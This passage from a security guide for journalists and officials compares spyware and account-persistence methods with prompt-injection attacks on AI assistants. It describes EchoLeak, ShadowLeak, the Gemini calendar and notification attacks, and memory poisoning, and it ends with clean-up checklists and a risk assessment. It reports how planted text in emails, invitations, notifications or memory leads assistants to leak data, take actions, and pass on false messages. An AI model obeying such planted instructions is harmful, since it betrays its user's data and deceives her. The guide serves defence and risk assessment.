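The delivery route is the same as in the Giles case, but persuasion works differently. Giles described the attacker's touches as "pillars of plausibility" and thought the unhurried pace had helped. A model that reads a single message does not come to trust a correspondent over several weeks. False claims of authority made little difference in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiment, while the style of a passage mattered a great deal in Ye and colleagues' tests. Some of the techniques that fooled Giles would therefore probably not work on a model.

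The attacker also learned something from every answer Giles gave, such as which date was bad, which account he had used or where he had got stuck. An attacker who emails instructions to an assistant usually hears nothing back unless the attack succeeds. The attacker then can't tell whether the spam filter caught the email, the model didn't follow it, or the user never asked about her mail that day. However, anyone can subscribe to the same assistant and test attacks on it first, as the researchers did, whereas Giles's attacker had no equivalent way to rehearse.

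An email meant for an assistant gives a filter something to find, because it has to contain the instruction somewhere in what the model reads. UNC6293's opening email only invited a reply and contained nothing harmful in itself, so a filter had little to catch. This difference favours defenders, though ShadowLeak and the Copilot flaw are evidence that filters can miss the instruction.

### Calendar invitations

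In late June 2025, UNC6293 also began sending targets calendar invitations to virtual meetings. According to Roncone and Shields, these contained ordinary Zoom and Google Meet links, along with a Microsoft login link for an application that the attacker controlled, so the attack still depended on the target clicking.

Four years earlier, the Israeli spyware company QuaDream had apparently attacked phones without needing the targets to click on anything. Citizen Lab's *Sweet QuaDreams* (2023) identified at least five people whose phones had traces of QuaDream's spyware or attacks, including journalists, opposition politicians and an NGO worker. Citizen Lab had high confidence in two of the cases, where several traces matched, and medium confidence in three, where only one did.

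In 2021, a QuaDream program ran on two phones that had what was then the newest version of iOS 14. In the one target's calendar it could examine, Citizen Lab found strange invitations from unknown iCloud accounts. iOS 14 added such invitations to the calendar without telling the owner. Citizen Lab suspects that a fault in how the phone processed the invitation file let the spyware in, but it could not recover the harmful part of the file. The spyware could delete calendar events from a given sender, which is consistent with this explanation. The infections, which left forensic traces, are therefore better established than the calendar's role in delivering the spyware, which is inferred.

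Each invitation had the title "Meeting" and the description "Notes". The wording did not matter, since nobody needed to read it. In the attacks on Google's assistant Gemini, by contrast, the invitation file is ordinary and the calendar handles it correctly, so the harm comes entirely from the text.

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) tested the Gemini web app, the Gemini phone app and Google Assistant, using only their own accounts. The attacker sends the user an email or calendar invitation, or shares a file. When the user later asks Gemini about her email or schedule, it also reads the attacker's text. The 14 attack scenarios they demonstrated included deleting a meeting, turning on a boiler, opening the windows of a flat, giving away the user's location, putting the user on video in a Zoom call, and taking information from the user's emails and meetings. The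 attacks that opened other phone apps worked only on Android.

The paper's best-known figure is that 73% of the threats it analysed pose a high to critical risk. The figure rests on a scale that the researchers adapted from car security. For impact, they take the worst of four ratings: financial, operational, safety and privacy. For likelihood, they score six factors from 0 to 3, where 3 is easiest for the attacker, and average them. Nearly every scenario has the same scores:

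- 3 for ordinary equipment, 3 for being possible at any time, and 3 for taking less than a day to prepare;
- 2 for needing some computing skill, 2 for needing the target's email address, and 2 for depending on a routine question from the user.

The average is 15/6, or 2.5, just above the 2.4 threshold for "very likely". The threshold hardly matters, because the researchers' chart ranks any threat with at least moderate impact as high or worse whether it is "likely" or "very likely". The 73% is therefore in effect the share of threats that would do at least moderate harm. It does not account for how often Gemini obeyed the planted text or how many people would want to try the attack.

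The researchers also assumed an ordinary private user facing adversaries such as a jealous spouse, a burglar or a marketer. They rated the theft of calendar events one step below the theft of emails. For a reporter whose calendar records where and when she meets a source, the two could be equally serious.

Nassi and colleagues reported their findings on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. In a statement that June, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had given it videos of the demonstrations. By then it had added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links, and classifiers that try to recognise injected instructions. The researchers estimated that countermeasures could reduce the risks to between very low and medium.

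Another calendar attack on Gemini followed within a year. In January 2026, the security company Miggo disclosed that an invitation could make Gemini summarise a user's private meetings and write the summary into a new calendar event, exposing it. Liad Eliyahu headed the research team, according to Doyle (2026) in *Researchers Show How Calendar Invites Can Be Weaponized in Google Gemini*. Press accounts differ on what the user had to do. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* reports that the attack needed no user interaction, while Android Authority's *This Gemini Calendar trick turns a simple invite into a privacy nightmare* (2026) reports that it started when the user asked Gemini about her schedule. Both can be right if "interaction" means opening or accepting the invitation. Google had added new protections by the time Miggo published, and SiliconANGLE's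 *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) called the flaw "now-mitigated".

The spyware case and the Gemini cases both used calendar entries to deliver the attack. A calendar accepts entries from other people, sometimes without its owner's approval, and software then processes them. Google Calendar users can limit automatic entries to senders they know. Nassi and colleagues point out that earlier contact may put an attacker among the known senders, so the setting gives less protection against a colleague or an acquaintance than against a stranger. It also would not have protected QuaDream's victims, because the flaw was in their phones rather than their settings.

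The two also differ in timing. QuaDream's invitation apparently took effect as the phone processed it, whereas an invitation meant for Gemini takes effect only when the user asks Gemini about her calendar. Nassi and colleagues could not decide whether to call this one click or none, since most people check their meetings several times a day.

### Messages that need no click

The clearest recent example of a zero-click attack on journalists used Paragon's Graphite spyware. On 29 April 2025, Apple warned a group of iPhone users that someone had targeted them with advanced spyware. Citizen Lab's *Graphite Caught* (2025) reports on two journalists from that group who agreed to forensic analysis. One was the Italian journalist Ciro Pellegrino. An indicator on the phones linked both attacks to the same Paragon customer, which Citizen Lab did not name.

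The attack, early in 2025, exploited a software flaw listed as CVE-2025-43200. Infosecurity Magazine's *European Journalists Targeted by Paragon Spyware, Citizen Lab Confirms* describes it as an error in how iOS handled photos or videos shared through an iCloud link, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. The phones were fully up to date (Paganini, 2025, *Paragon Graphite Spyware used a zero-day exploit*), so Pellegrino could not have prevented the infection by updating, whereas Kouloglou might have. Apple fixed the flaw in iOS 18.3.1.

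Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found the best-known counterpart in an AI assistant, an attack called EchoLeak that let an outsider steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending one email to an employee. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the sequence in *EchoLeak*. The email sits in the mailbox until the employee asks Copilot about something at work. Copilot then retrieves the email along with internal material, follows the instructions in the email, and produces an answer that causes the employee's software to send confidential details to the attacker's server. The employee doesn't have to click on anything, and the answer doesn't reveal that an outside email contributed to it.

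Aim Labs had to get past several existing defences in Copilot, including a classifier for injected instructions and a filter for outside links. Microsoft scored the flaw, EchoLeak, at 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5. These scores reflect how much damage a flaw allows and how easy it is to exploit, not how likely anyone is to use it. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, told customers they didn't need to do anything, and reported no sign of real attacks.

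Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, which is fair if "real-world" means the attack worked on a commercial product. But EchoLeak was a test, whereas Graphite was used against real victims.

"Zero-click" also covers two different kinds of attack here. The journalists' iPhones processed the hostile file without any action by their owners. EchoLeak needed the employee to ask Copilot a question, though any of her ordinary questions might be enough. Graphite gave its operator access to the whole phone, while EchoLeak exposed only what Copilot could read for that employee.

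A June 2026 disclosure narrows that gap. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) reported that a single phone notification could redirect Gemini's voice assistant on Android. The researcher Or Yair, one of the three behind the calendar attacks, had found that the part of Gemini that reads notifications could treat their text as instructions. The notification could come from WhatsApp, Signal, Slack, Instagram, Messenger or an ordinary text message. The sender therefore needed no email address, only a way to make the phone show a message.

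The Hacker News (2026) reports that Yair got Gemini to announce a false message as if it came from someone the user knew, open connected windows, and make the phone join a Zoom call with video. Yair also had it save a false fact about the user in its memory and schedule a daily reading of the user's recent messages. Encryption in apps such as Signal does not prevent this, because Gemini reads the notification on the phone itself. Someone who keeps her mail away from AI tools and talks to sources only on Signal could still have been exposed if she let Gemini read her notifications.

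The false message may be the most worrying result for an official. The calendar attacks and EchoLeak used the assistant to act or to leak data, but here it could also pass on a lie in its own voice. A driver who hears that her manager wants some documents in a certain folder has little reason to doubt it and cannot easily look at the screen. The attacker has to manipulate the model and then deceive the person, and the second step is much easier because the assistant announces the message.

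Google again fixed the problem on its own servers, this time by improving its classifiers. TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* reports that the researchers found no evidence of real-world use.

### What a fix removes

The provider of a hosted assistant can fix a weakness only after learning of it and working out how. For five of the six AI findings, the time between the report and the fix is known at least roughly.

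| Finding | Reported to the vendor | Fixed | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot email flaw | February 2024 | July 2024 | About 5 months |
| EchoLeak (Copilot) | January 2025 | May 2025 | About 4 months |
| *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Gemini) | 22 February 2025 | By 26 June 2025 | Up to 4 months |
| ShadowLeak (ChatGPT) | June 2025 | Early August 2025 | 1 to 2 months |
| Gemini notifications | 17 August 2025 | By 14 November 2025 | Up to 3 months |

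Anyone else who had discovered one of these attacks could have used it during those months, and for an unknown time before. Users had no update to install that would have protected them.

Apple's repair also differs in kind from Google's. Apple removed a specific coding error, so iPhones running iOS 18.3.1 no longer have it. When Google improves a classifier, one type of message becomes less likely to get through, but a differently worded message may still succeed. These improvements don't remove the underlying weakness, which is that the model reads instructions and other people's text in the same stream.

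Researchers reported new attacks after both Microsoft and Google had added defences. Microsoft fixed the first Copilot flaw in July 2024, but by January 2025 Aim Labs had found another way to take data from Copilot by email, this time without needing a click. Google had its calendar defences in place by June 2025. Yair reported a way around them in August, using notifications, and Miggo's calendar attack became public in January 2026.

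Google's fixes did make attacks harder, at least for this product. After the first calendar findings, Google added a check on whether a user's "yes" made sense as approval for a sensitive action. When Yair tried to trigger such an action out of nowhere, Gemini refused every time, and he had to devise a more elaborate attack.

Phones remain vulnerable too, because spyware vendors such as Intellexa keep finding new flaws. But an owner who installs an update can be certain that the flaws it fixes are gone. Users of AI assistants have no such certainty about a known attack, because even an assistant's maker can only measure how often variations of the attack still succeed.

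### Web pages and advertising

A planted web page is a poor way to reach one chosen person because the attacker has to get her to visit it. Spyware companies have solved this problem with advertising, which can put hostile material on a page the target already reads.

Most online advertisements come from an automated auction. When someone opens a page or an app that shows advertisements, an exchange sends details about the device to many potential buyers, and the winner's advertisement appears a fraction of a second later. The details usually include an advertising ID rather than a name. Buyers can collect these details without winning the auction, or even intending to win. Arielle Garcia, who heads the advertising watchdog Check My Ads, told the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) in June 2026 that someone can use this data to go after a particular journalist.

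Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection*, published on 15 October 2026, publicly confirmed for the first time that attackers had delivered zero-click spyware through targeted advertisements, a technique Citizen Lab calls AdFection. Discover-Tech, an Israeli firm that presented itself as an advertising business, supplied the platform, which let spyware companies profile millions of people, identify them, and infect chosen devices when an advertisement appeared on the screen. Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection Executive Summary* reports no evidence that Discover-Tech did any legitimate advertising. One client was Candiru, an Israeli spyware vendor that the US government blacklisted in 2021. Citizen Lab found with high confidence that Candiru's spyware had infected devices at the broadcaster Al Jazeera.

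The number of victims is less clear. Smalley (2026), in *Zero-click spyware infecting devices through online ads, researchers say*, writes that the advertisements infected the devices of at least 45 Al Jazeera journalists. EconoTimes' *Citizen Lab Links Discover-Tech Ads to Candiru Spyware Attacks* (2026) reports that attackers targeted at least 45 devices in 2024 and 2025, and specifies that this is not a count of confirmed infections. The safer reading is that attackers targeted at least 45 devices and infected an unknown number of them.

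Discover-Tech's reach was much wider than its list of victims. *Google drops ad vendor it listed since 2020 after 45-device spyware attack* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it bid on 3.77 billion advertising slots across almost 200,000 apps and sites in four months. Most of this activity probably served to track people and gather information, not to infect them. The advertisements also appeared on networks at NATO, and Confiant, a security company running a parallel investigation, found signs of them at the US Department of Defense, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the International Criminal Court. An advertisement on a network does not mean a device there was infected, and Smalley reports that the researchers gave no figure for officials. Google and other large platforms have since blocked Discover-Tech.

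Intellexa developed a similar system, Aladdin, to deliver Predator. According to leaked company material that Amnesty International reviewed, viewing the advertisement is enough to infect the phone. The system identifies the target by her public IP address, which a government customer can obtain from a mobile operator in its own country. Based on its study of Predator servers, Amnesty believes working Predator systems supported Aladdin in 2024. Vögele identified two advertising firms that may be connected to Aladdin. No Aladdin victim has been publicly named, so the evidence for its use is weaker than for AdFection.

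Amnesty International expects such methods to spread because people increasingly distrust unknown links and true zero-click attacks are becoming harder and more expensive. An advertisement lets the operator use browser flaws it would otherwise exploit through a link in something close to a zero-click attack.

How much of this applies to assistants that browse the web is mostly inference. A web page can redirect an assistant, as Greshake and colleagues demonstrated on Bing Chat in 2023. In the ShadowLeak test, browsing gave the attacker a way to get data out, but the instructions had arrived by email. AdFection and Aladdin exploit browser faults to install software on a device, which has no direct equivalent in an assistant that reads text. They are evidence that spyware customers can use advertisements to reach selected people, but not that anyone has reached an assistant this way.

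Selecting the target may also fail. Aladdin selects targets by internet address, and advertising profiles are tied to a device. If an assistant fetches pages from its provider's servers, the site and its advertisers receive the request from the provider's machine and would have little to connect the visit with a particular journalist. People who use this kind of assistant may therefore be harder to target, but this is inferred from how the systems work, and no published test settles it. It does not apply to browsers with a built-in assistant, because they load pages on the user's own computer.

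An Aladdin advertisement could appear on a trusted news site, so avoiding dubious sites would not have protected the target. This lesson probably carries over to assistants, because web pages often include text from people other than the publisher. An assistant that reads only reputable sites may still take in text the publisher didn't write.

### Which assistant the target uses

Before sending anything, a Graphite or Predator operator has to know what phone the target has and, preferably, which software version it runs. An attacker targeting an assistant needs to know which product the target uses, which accounts it can read, and which features are turned on. For instance, the notification attack worked only on Android phones where Gemini could read notifications, and EchoLeak would have been useless against someone whose employer did not have Copilot.

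These facts are harder to find than a phone number, but an attacker can sometimes guess them. The flaws in Copilot and Gemini all concerned an assistant from the same company that ran the mailbox, calendar or phone, so the account suggests which assistant to expect. Nassi and colleagues accordingly assumed that the attacker knew only the target's email address. Knowing the target's employer narrows the possibilities further. Reddy and Gujral put the number of businesses using Copilot at more than 10,000 by mid-2024, and if a newsroom or ministry announces which assistant its staff use, the attacker has little left to guess.

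ShadowLeak differs in this respect because the mailbox was Google's and the agent was OpenAI's. A Gmail address doesn't show whether its owner has connected it to ChatGPT. Someone who uses a separate assistant and doesn't discuss it publicly is therefore harder to target, but only until an attacker finds out which assistant they use or tries several possibilities.

An attacker who doesn't know which assistant a target uses can easily try several, which limits how much protection this uncertainty gives. A spyware operator who sends a zero-click exploit to the wrong phone risks exposing a flaw worth millions, whereas an email with instructions for the wrong assistant will probably just sit in the mailbox. It remains there as evidence, however, and unlike a failed phone exploit, it contains text that the target might recognise as strange if she reads it.

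## Compare ways of keeping access

A single successful attack seldom gives an attacker everything, because a reporter's sources write to her over months and a negotiation can last a year. Attackers who want to spy on them therefore want persistence, meaning any way to keep or regain access. Persistence works differently on phones, in online accounts and in AI assistants, and a step that ends it in one often has no effect in another.

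### Phones that operators infect again

In 2016, Pegasus could survive an iPhone restart because the flaw used to infect the phone also let the spyware start again, according to Amnesty International's *Forensic Methodology Report* (2021). By 2021, Amnesty's examinations suggested that Pegasus no longer did this on iPhones. A modern iPhone checks its system software every time it starts, so an operator who wants spyware to start by itself also needs a way past those checks. Most operators now run the spyware only in the phone's working memory, which a restart clears. *Mobile Phones Threat Landscape Since 2015* (2025), from the French government's cyber-incident team, CERT-FR, describes this as usual for zero-click spyware and notes that the attacker has to reinfect the phone after each restart.

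In June 2023 Securelist, Kaspersky's security research site, described an iPhone implant of this kind called TriangleDB. If the phone restarted, the attackers had to repeat the whole attack, starting with another iMessage with a harmful attachment. Otherwise, the implant deleted itself after 30 days unless the attackers extended the period. Kaspersky had earlier reported, in a passage quoted by the security writer Bruce Schneier, that the timelines of several phones suggested reinfection after restarts. The oldest traces were from 2019.

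Marczak (2025), a researcher at the Citizen Lab, describes two ways an operator can regain access to a phone after a restart. The operator can send the exploit again from outside or make the phone fetch and process one as it restarts. With the second method, a restart might shut the operator out only briefly.

Examiners have found many repeat infections. Spyware infected the iPhone of the Moroccan journalist Omar Radi on 11 February 2019, and the network records of one spyware process cover about two hours and twenty minutes. A second infection that September left records covering about 28 hours, and Amnesty International found further attempts in January 2020. On a Rwandan activist's phone, an attack on 17 May 2021 apparently failed, but attacks on 18 and 23 June succeeded. Kouloglou's second infection came four and a half months after his first, and the traces Citizen Lab found of it cover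 less than 22 hours. The spyware may have run for longer in all these cases, since these records are incomplete.

Anyone an operator has attacked once should therefore expect another attempt. A restart can end an infection, but the operator still has the same reason to want access, and a device found clean in May could be infected in June. However, each new attempt leaves fresh traces and may fail if an update installed in the meantime has blocked the exploit.

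CERT-FR advises people to restart their phones regularly, but it tells anyone who receives a threat notification to contact its experts and avoid handling the phone. It does not explain the difference, which is probably meant to preserve evidence. Amnesty found that examiners can recover this kind of spyware only by extracting it from memory before the phone restarts.

Some attackers do not need persistence. Lookout's *Attackers Wielding DarkSword Threaten iOS Users* (2026) describes an iPhone attack that a group, probably Russian, placed on hacked Ukrainian websites, including those of a news agency and an appeals court. Within minutes at most, the attack collected emails, saved passwords, photos, and Telegram and WhatsApp histories, then deleted its own files and stopped. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) reports that surveillance vendors and other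 suspected state groups also used DarkSword, against people in Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Malaysia. Two of the three spyware programs that Google saw attackers install this way were backdoors, which stay in contact with the operator and take new commands, and one could record through the microphone.

The choice between them probably depends on what the operator wants. Copying an archive of messages takes a few minutes, but to hear next week's meeting the operator has to keep the spyware on the phone or reinfect it. An operator who copies saved passwords during a short infection can also try them on other accounts long after the spyware is gone.

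### Account settings that keep an attacker in

An attacker who gets into an account can often stay there by using features the provider built for customers. This method leaves no malicious program for a security tool to find, and restarting the phone does not end the attacker's access.

The app-specific passwords that Keir Giles gave away are one example. Each one works until someone cancels it. Google cancels them when the owner changes the main password, but people who use other providers should delete each one rather than rely on a password change.

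Mail forwarding is simpler still. A setting in the mailbox sends a copy of each new message to another address, so the attacker no longer has to log in. Changing the password or signing out every device therefore doesn't stop it. The attacker gets only mail that arrives after forwarding is turned on, but that may be enough for someone watching a reporter's future contacts.

Authorised apps are harder to recognise. When a user allows an outside app into a Google or Microsoft account, the provider uses a system called OAuth to give the app its own digital key. The app never receives the password, so its access may continue after the user changes the password. DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* cites findings by the security company Volexity that suspected Russian attackers used Signal and WhatsApp messages to trick people into granting such access to Microsoft 365. An assistant's connector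 usually appears in the same list of authorised apps, so a user who checks that list for intruders can also see which assistants can read her mail.

### Extra devices on Signal and WhatsApp

Signal and WhatsApp users can read their messages on a second device, such as a computer or tablet, which they link to their account by scanning a QR code. *Signals of Trouble* (Black, 2025), a report from Google's threat analysts, found that several Russian-aligned groups had disguised these codes as group invitations, security alerts or instructions from Signal. A target who scanned one linked the attacker's device to her account, and new messages then reached her and the attacker at the same time.

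The encryption still works in these cases, since Signal treats the attacker's device as a genuine recipient. Black warns that the access can go unnoticed for a long time, because no central system watches for newly linked devices. Attackers can also link a device without phishing. Russian military hackers helped troops link Signal accounts on phones captured on the battlefield, so a few minutes with an unlocked phone can be enough. In November 2024, according to CERT-FR, another reportedly Russian group used a similar method on WhatsApp against supporters of Ukraine in government, diplomacy and research. Signal has since added protections against such phishing.

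Accounts differ on how much a linked device can read. Black mentions only future messages. SecurityWeek, reporting on a later campaign in Germany, says the attackers could also read past chats and see address books. Particle.news' *Germany Warns of State-Backed Signal Phishing Targeting Senior Officials and Journalists* puts the limit at the last 45 days of messages. In 2025, Signal began letting newly linked devices copy recent message history, which probably explains the difference. A victim should assume that the attacker has read at least the past several weeks of messages.

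Official warnings became more frequent in 2026. According to heise online's *Signal phishing attacks*, Germany's domestic intelligence service and cybersecurity agency warned in February of attacks on politicians, military personnel, diplomats and investigative journalists, and later updated the warning. Dutch intelligence services issued their own warning in March.

That month, *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* (2026), from the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, said that the campaign had given attackers access to thousands of accounts worldwide. It distinguishes linking from a full takeover, in which the victim hands over a PIN and a verification code. A takeover locks the victim out, which soon alerts her. Linking leaves her access intact, so it is the better method for an attacker who wants to keep reading her messages. The agencies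 do not say how many accounts were compromised by each method, or how many belonged to journalists.

In June, FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (2026) attributed the campaign to officers of Russia's Federal Security Service and others working for its military services. The attackers had begun asking for backup recovery keys, which open the stored copy of a user's messages. A stolen key remains valid even if the victim opens a new account with the same phone number, and it might let the attacker take over that account too. To block future downloads, the victim has to generate a new key in the app's settings, but the attacker keeps any backup already downloaded.

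### What stays behind in an assistant

Several of the attacks on assistants described so far resemble DarkSword. EchoLeak, for instance, would have taken the data Copilot could read while answering one question. An attack has a lasting effect only if it leaves something the assistant will use later, such as a memory entry, a scheduled task, or a message or document it can read again.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated the memory problem in ChatGPT in 2024. Untrusted material could add an entry to the assistant's memory that made ChatGPT's Mac app send the user's later conversations to a server Rehberger controlled. Starting a new chat did not help, because ChatGPT brings its memories into each one. By the time Rehberger published the attack that September, OpenAI had blocked the route used to send the conversations out, but untrusted material could still change the memory.

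In later tests of Gemini notifications, Or Yair produced two lasting effects, a false memory and the scheduled reading of messages. Both were research demonstrations with no known victims.

There is better evidence that companies try to change assistants' memories to promote themselves. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. It found 50 distinct attempts to influence an assistant's memory, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. Most used a "Summarize with AI" button on the company's website. Clicking the button opened the reader's assistant with a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The most aggressive attempts tried to store whole passages of advertising. Microsoft says that every company was a real business and that one sold security products.

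This counts as observed in use, but the figures describe attempts. Microsoft does not report how many people clicked or how many assistants stored the entry. It says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in Copilot. The true number of companies is probably well above 31, because the review covered only links that passed through email and ready-made tools let companies add such buttons to a website.

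The study shows that attempts to change assistants' memories take little effort and are already common, but it does not show that anyone has tried this on a particular journalist or official. A company gains from every reader whose assistant recommends it, while a spy is interested in one person and usually wants her data. To get that data, the spy also needs an exfiltration route like the one OpenAI closed in 2024.

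Someone who only wants to influence a person does not need such a route. In a hypothetical example from Microsoft, an assistant's memory describes one news outlet as the most reliable. When the user asks for the day's news, the assistant gives that outlet's view of every story, and the user believes the summary is balanced. The cause would be hard to trace. In another of Microsoft's examples, a finance chief receives a biased recommendation weeks after clicking a button and no longer remembers the click.

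A false statement about a colleague or a preferred contact may be harder to spot in a user's list of memories than advertising, because it could look like something she once told the assistant herself. Advertising has to name the product, which gives her a fair chance of noticing it when she opens the list.

A scheduled task can be more serious than a memory entry because it runs without waiting for a question. It is also easier to recognise, since most people have few such tasks and know what they set up. A connector that the user set up does not give the attacker access by itself, but it lets the assistant read private data until the user removes it. If an old message or shared document contains planted instructions, the assistant may read it again whenever a question seems related, because clearing the memory does not remove the message or document. These last points are inferences from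 how assistants retrieve material, and no published case tests how long such a document would remain effective.

### How the three compare

Phone spyware is almost invisible to its victim but seldom lasts long without new effort from the operator. An attacker's access to an account or assistant is usually visible on a settings page, but it can last for years if the owner never looks there.

| What the attacker relies on | How long access can last | Does a new password or phone end it? | Can the victim see it? |
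|---|---|---|---|
| Phone spyware | Minutes to weeks, often until a restart. The operator may then infect the phone again. | A new phone ends the infection, but a new password does not. | Rarely. It usually takes a forensic examination. |
| App-specific password | Until someone cancels it | A new password ends it at Google, but perhaps not elsewhere. A new phone does not. | Yes, in the account's security settings |
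| Mail forwarding | Until someone removes the setting | No | Yes, in the mail settings |
| Authorised app | Until the user or provider withdraws permission | A new phone does not, and a new password may not. | Yes, though the app may have a harmless name |
| Linked Signal or WhatsApp device | Until someone removes the device | Do not rely on either. | Yes, in the app's list of linked devices |
| Stolen backup recovery key | Until the user generates a new key | No, even with a new account on the same number | No |
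| Entry in assistant memory | Until someone deletes it or the provider changes how memory works | No, because the provider stores it with the account | Usually, if she reads the list and recognises the entry as false |
| Scheduled task in an assistant | Until someone deletes it or it expires | No, for the same reason | Yes, in the list of tasks |
| Message or document the assistant reads again | As long as the assistant can reach it and still follows it | No | Only if she finds the item and understands what it does |

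Most of the entries in the table can survive a password change and a new phone, which are often a frightened person's first steps. Both steps are sensible, but new phones tend to restore old accounts automatically, so a forwarding rule or memory entry could keep working after the switch.

### What to review and revoke

Anyone who has received a threat notification should contact a forensic helper before restarting, wiping or replacing the phone. The rest of the clean-up should happen on a different device, because a spyware operator could see new passwords typed on the phone. Photographing each suspicious entry before deleting it may preserve evidence, and the provider's logs may show when the entry appeared.

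To end access through a phone:

- Have an expert examine it first. Citizen Lab advises people who get an Apple notification to ask family members and close colleagues to seek screening too.
- Install every available update and restart the phone once the examiner has finished.
- Treat every password saved on the phone as stolen, even if the spyware appears to have gone.

To end access through an email or cloud account:

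- Change the password and sign out all other devices.
- Delete every app-specific password, then create new ones only for programs that still need them.
- Remove forwarding addresses, and any mail filters that forward or hide messages.
- Withdraw permission from every outside app that the owner does not recognise or no longer uses.
- Check that the recovery email address and phone number still belong to the owner.

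To end access through Signal, WhatsApp or a similar app:

- Open the list of linked devices and remove any that the owner cannot identify. Black advises people at risk to check this list regularly, even if nothing seems wrong.
- Generate a new backup recovery key if there is any chance that someone has seen the old one.
- Look through the members of group chats for duplicate or fake accounts, as FBI and CISA recommend. An attacker who has lost access to one person's account may still be in a group under another name.

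To end access through an AI assistant:

- Delete the message, invitation or shared file that carried the instructions, or remove the assistant's access to it. This should come first, because the assistant might otherwise read it again during the clean-up.
- Read every stored memory and delete any that are false or unfamiliar. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, the list is under "Saved memories" in the personalization settings, where the user can also turn memory off. Microsoft suggests asking the assistant to explain any odd recommendation, but the same memory may affect its explanation, so the list is a better guide.
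- Delete unfamiliar scheduled tasks, and any old ones that still read mail or messages.
- Disconnect the connectors that the user does not need. She should also withdraw the assistant's permission in the mail or cloud account, in case the connection remains active there.
- Sign out unknown sessions. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* reports that ChatGPT users can now review their active sessions and log out individual devices.

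A helper who is short of time should start with whatever is still sending data out, usually forwarding rules, linked devices and scheduled tasks. Removing them does not recover what an attacker has already copied. A reporter who finds a strange device linked to her Signal account can remove it in seconds, but she should assume that the attacker knows about every source who appears in the chats available on that device.

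## Judge how likely the attack is today

As of 5 December 2026, no case of targeted prompt injection against a named journalist, activist or official is publicly known, and no one has publicly attributed an attack on a person's AI assistant to a state group. Citizen Lab's newest surveillance reports cover Pegasus on the phones of Serbian government critics and Candiru's spyware at Al Jazeera. But researchers have made prompt injection work against several major assistants, so the lack of known victims needs explaining.

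### The nearest known cases

The closest case involving a state-aligned group became public around the start of September 2026. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) reports that malware used against a target in Ukraine contained text the group had planted to stop AI security tools from examining the code. ESET, the security company that disclosed the case, calls the group Russia-aligned, which is a weaker claim than saying that the Russian state runs it. Although no one's assistant was the target, the case shows that at least one group with political targets already knows how to use planted instructions.

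Criminals have used prompt injection more widely. *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, describes a wave of break-ins in March 2026 by a group called TeamPCP. The group tampered with software components that many companies use, stole credentials for AI services, and used prompt injection to manipulate coding assistants and AI security scanners. Australian police have since arrested two alleged members.

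In another break-in Mandiant investigated, a developer's coding assistant recommended a software package that the attacker had poisoned. The attacker then spread a self-copying program through about 100 of the company's internal code repositories. Mandiant blames the poisoned package and a hijacked session, so this was not clearly prompt injection. But the case helps explain why developers have been early targets. A coding assistant can often run programs and reach the passwords for whole systems, and an attack that works on one developer may work on thousands. A reporter's assistant gives access to one person's mail, which is worth little to most criminals.

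Darktrace's *How email-delivered prompt injection attacks can target enterprise AI* (May 2026) put the number of confirmed victims of prompt injection at no more than a handful. Darktrace sells email security, so it had no commercial reason to play down the threat.

### What the silence can prove

The lack of public cases is fairly good evidence against a large campaign but poor evidence against a small one. If each attack had a 2% chance of becoming public within a year, the chance that 50 attacks would all stay secret would be about 36% (0.98^50). For 500 attacks, it would be about 0.004%. Nobody has measured the real chance of discovery, and discoveries are not independent. A single blind spot could hide every attack, while an examiner who learns to recognise one may soon find dozens.

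The chance of discovery is probably low, because independent examiners can't search the provider's servers and the victim may have nothing odd to show them. A reporter might go to a forensic lab about a strange link, but almost certainly not about a slightly wrong summary of her email.

Attacks also take time to discover. Stelios Kouloglou learned of his first Pegasus infection three and a half years after it happened, and the advertising attacks on Al Jazeera in 2024 and 2025 became public only in October 2026. Assistants that read people's mail have been common for less than three and a half years. Even if investigators found attacks on assistants as often as attacks on phones, many from the past year would probably still be undiscovered.

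Investigators also know more than they publish. When Amnesty International checked whether the leaked Intellexa files were genuine, it compared them partly with technical evidence it had never published. A laboratory could be investigating a case involving an AI assistant now without saying so.

But providers can see much of what happens on their own systems, and some publish regular reports on state hackers. Google, for example, described APT42's use of Gemini in some detail. A security company that found the first state attack on a journalist's assistant would gain a lot of attention by announcing it. The provider whose assistant had leaked the data would have less reason to publicise it, but hundreds of such cases across several companies would be hard to keep quiet.

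### Instructions planted on the public web

The best counts come from the public web, which anyone can search. Google searched Common Crawl, an archive that stores two to three billion pages in each monthly snapshot, for phrases typical of prompt injection. Most of the matches came from articles and research papers about the subject, so Google had Gemini judge what each passage was for and whether it looked out of place on the page, and then had people check the results.

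Most of the rest were pranks, attempts to promote a business, guidance for AI summaries, or requests that AI systems stay away. Google's example of attempted data theft was a website owner's experiment, and Google saw no significant use of the methods researchers published in 2025.

The 32% rise covers everything Google classed as malicious, including attempts to delete a user's files. Google gives no count, so the rise could be a few dozen pages or many thousands. Google compared November 2025 with February 2026, too short a period to distinguish a lasting trend from a few website owners copying each other.

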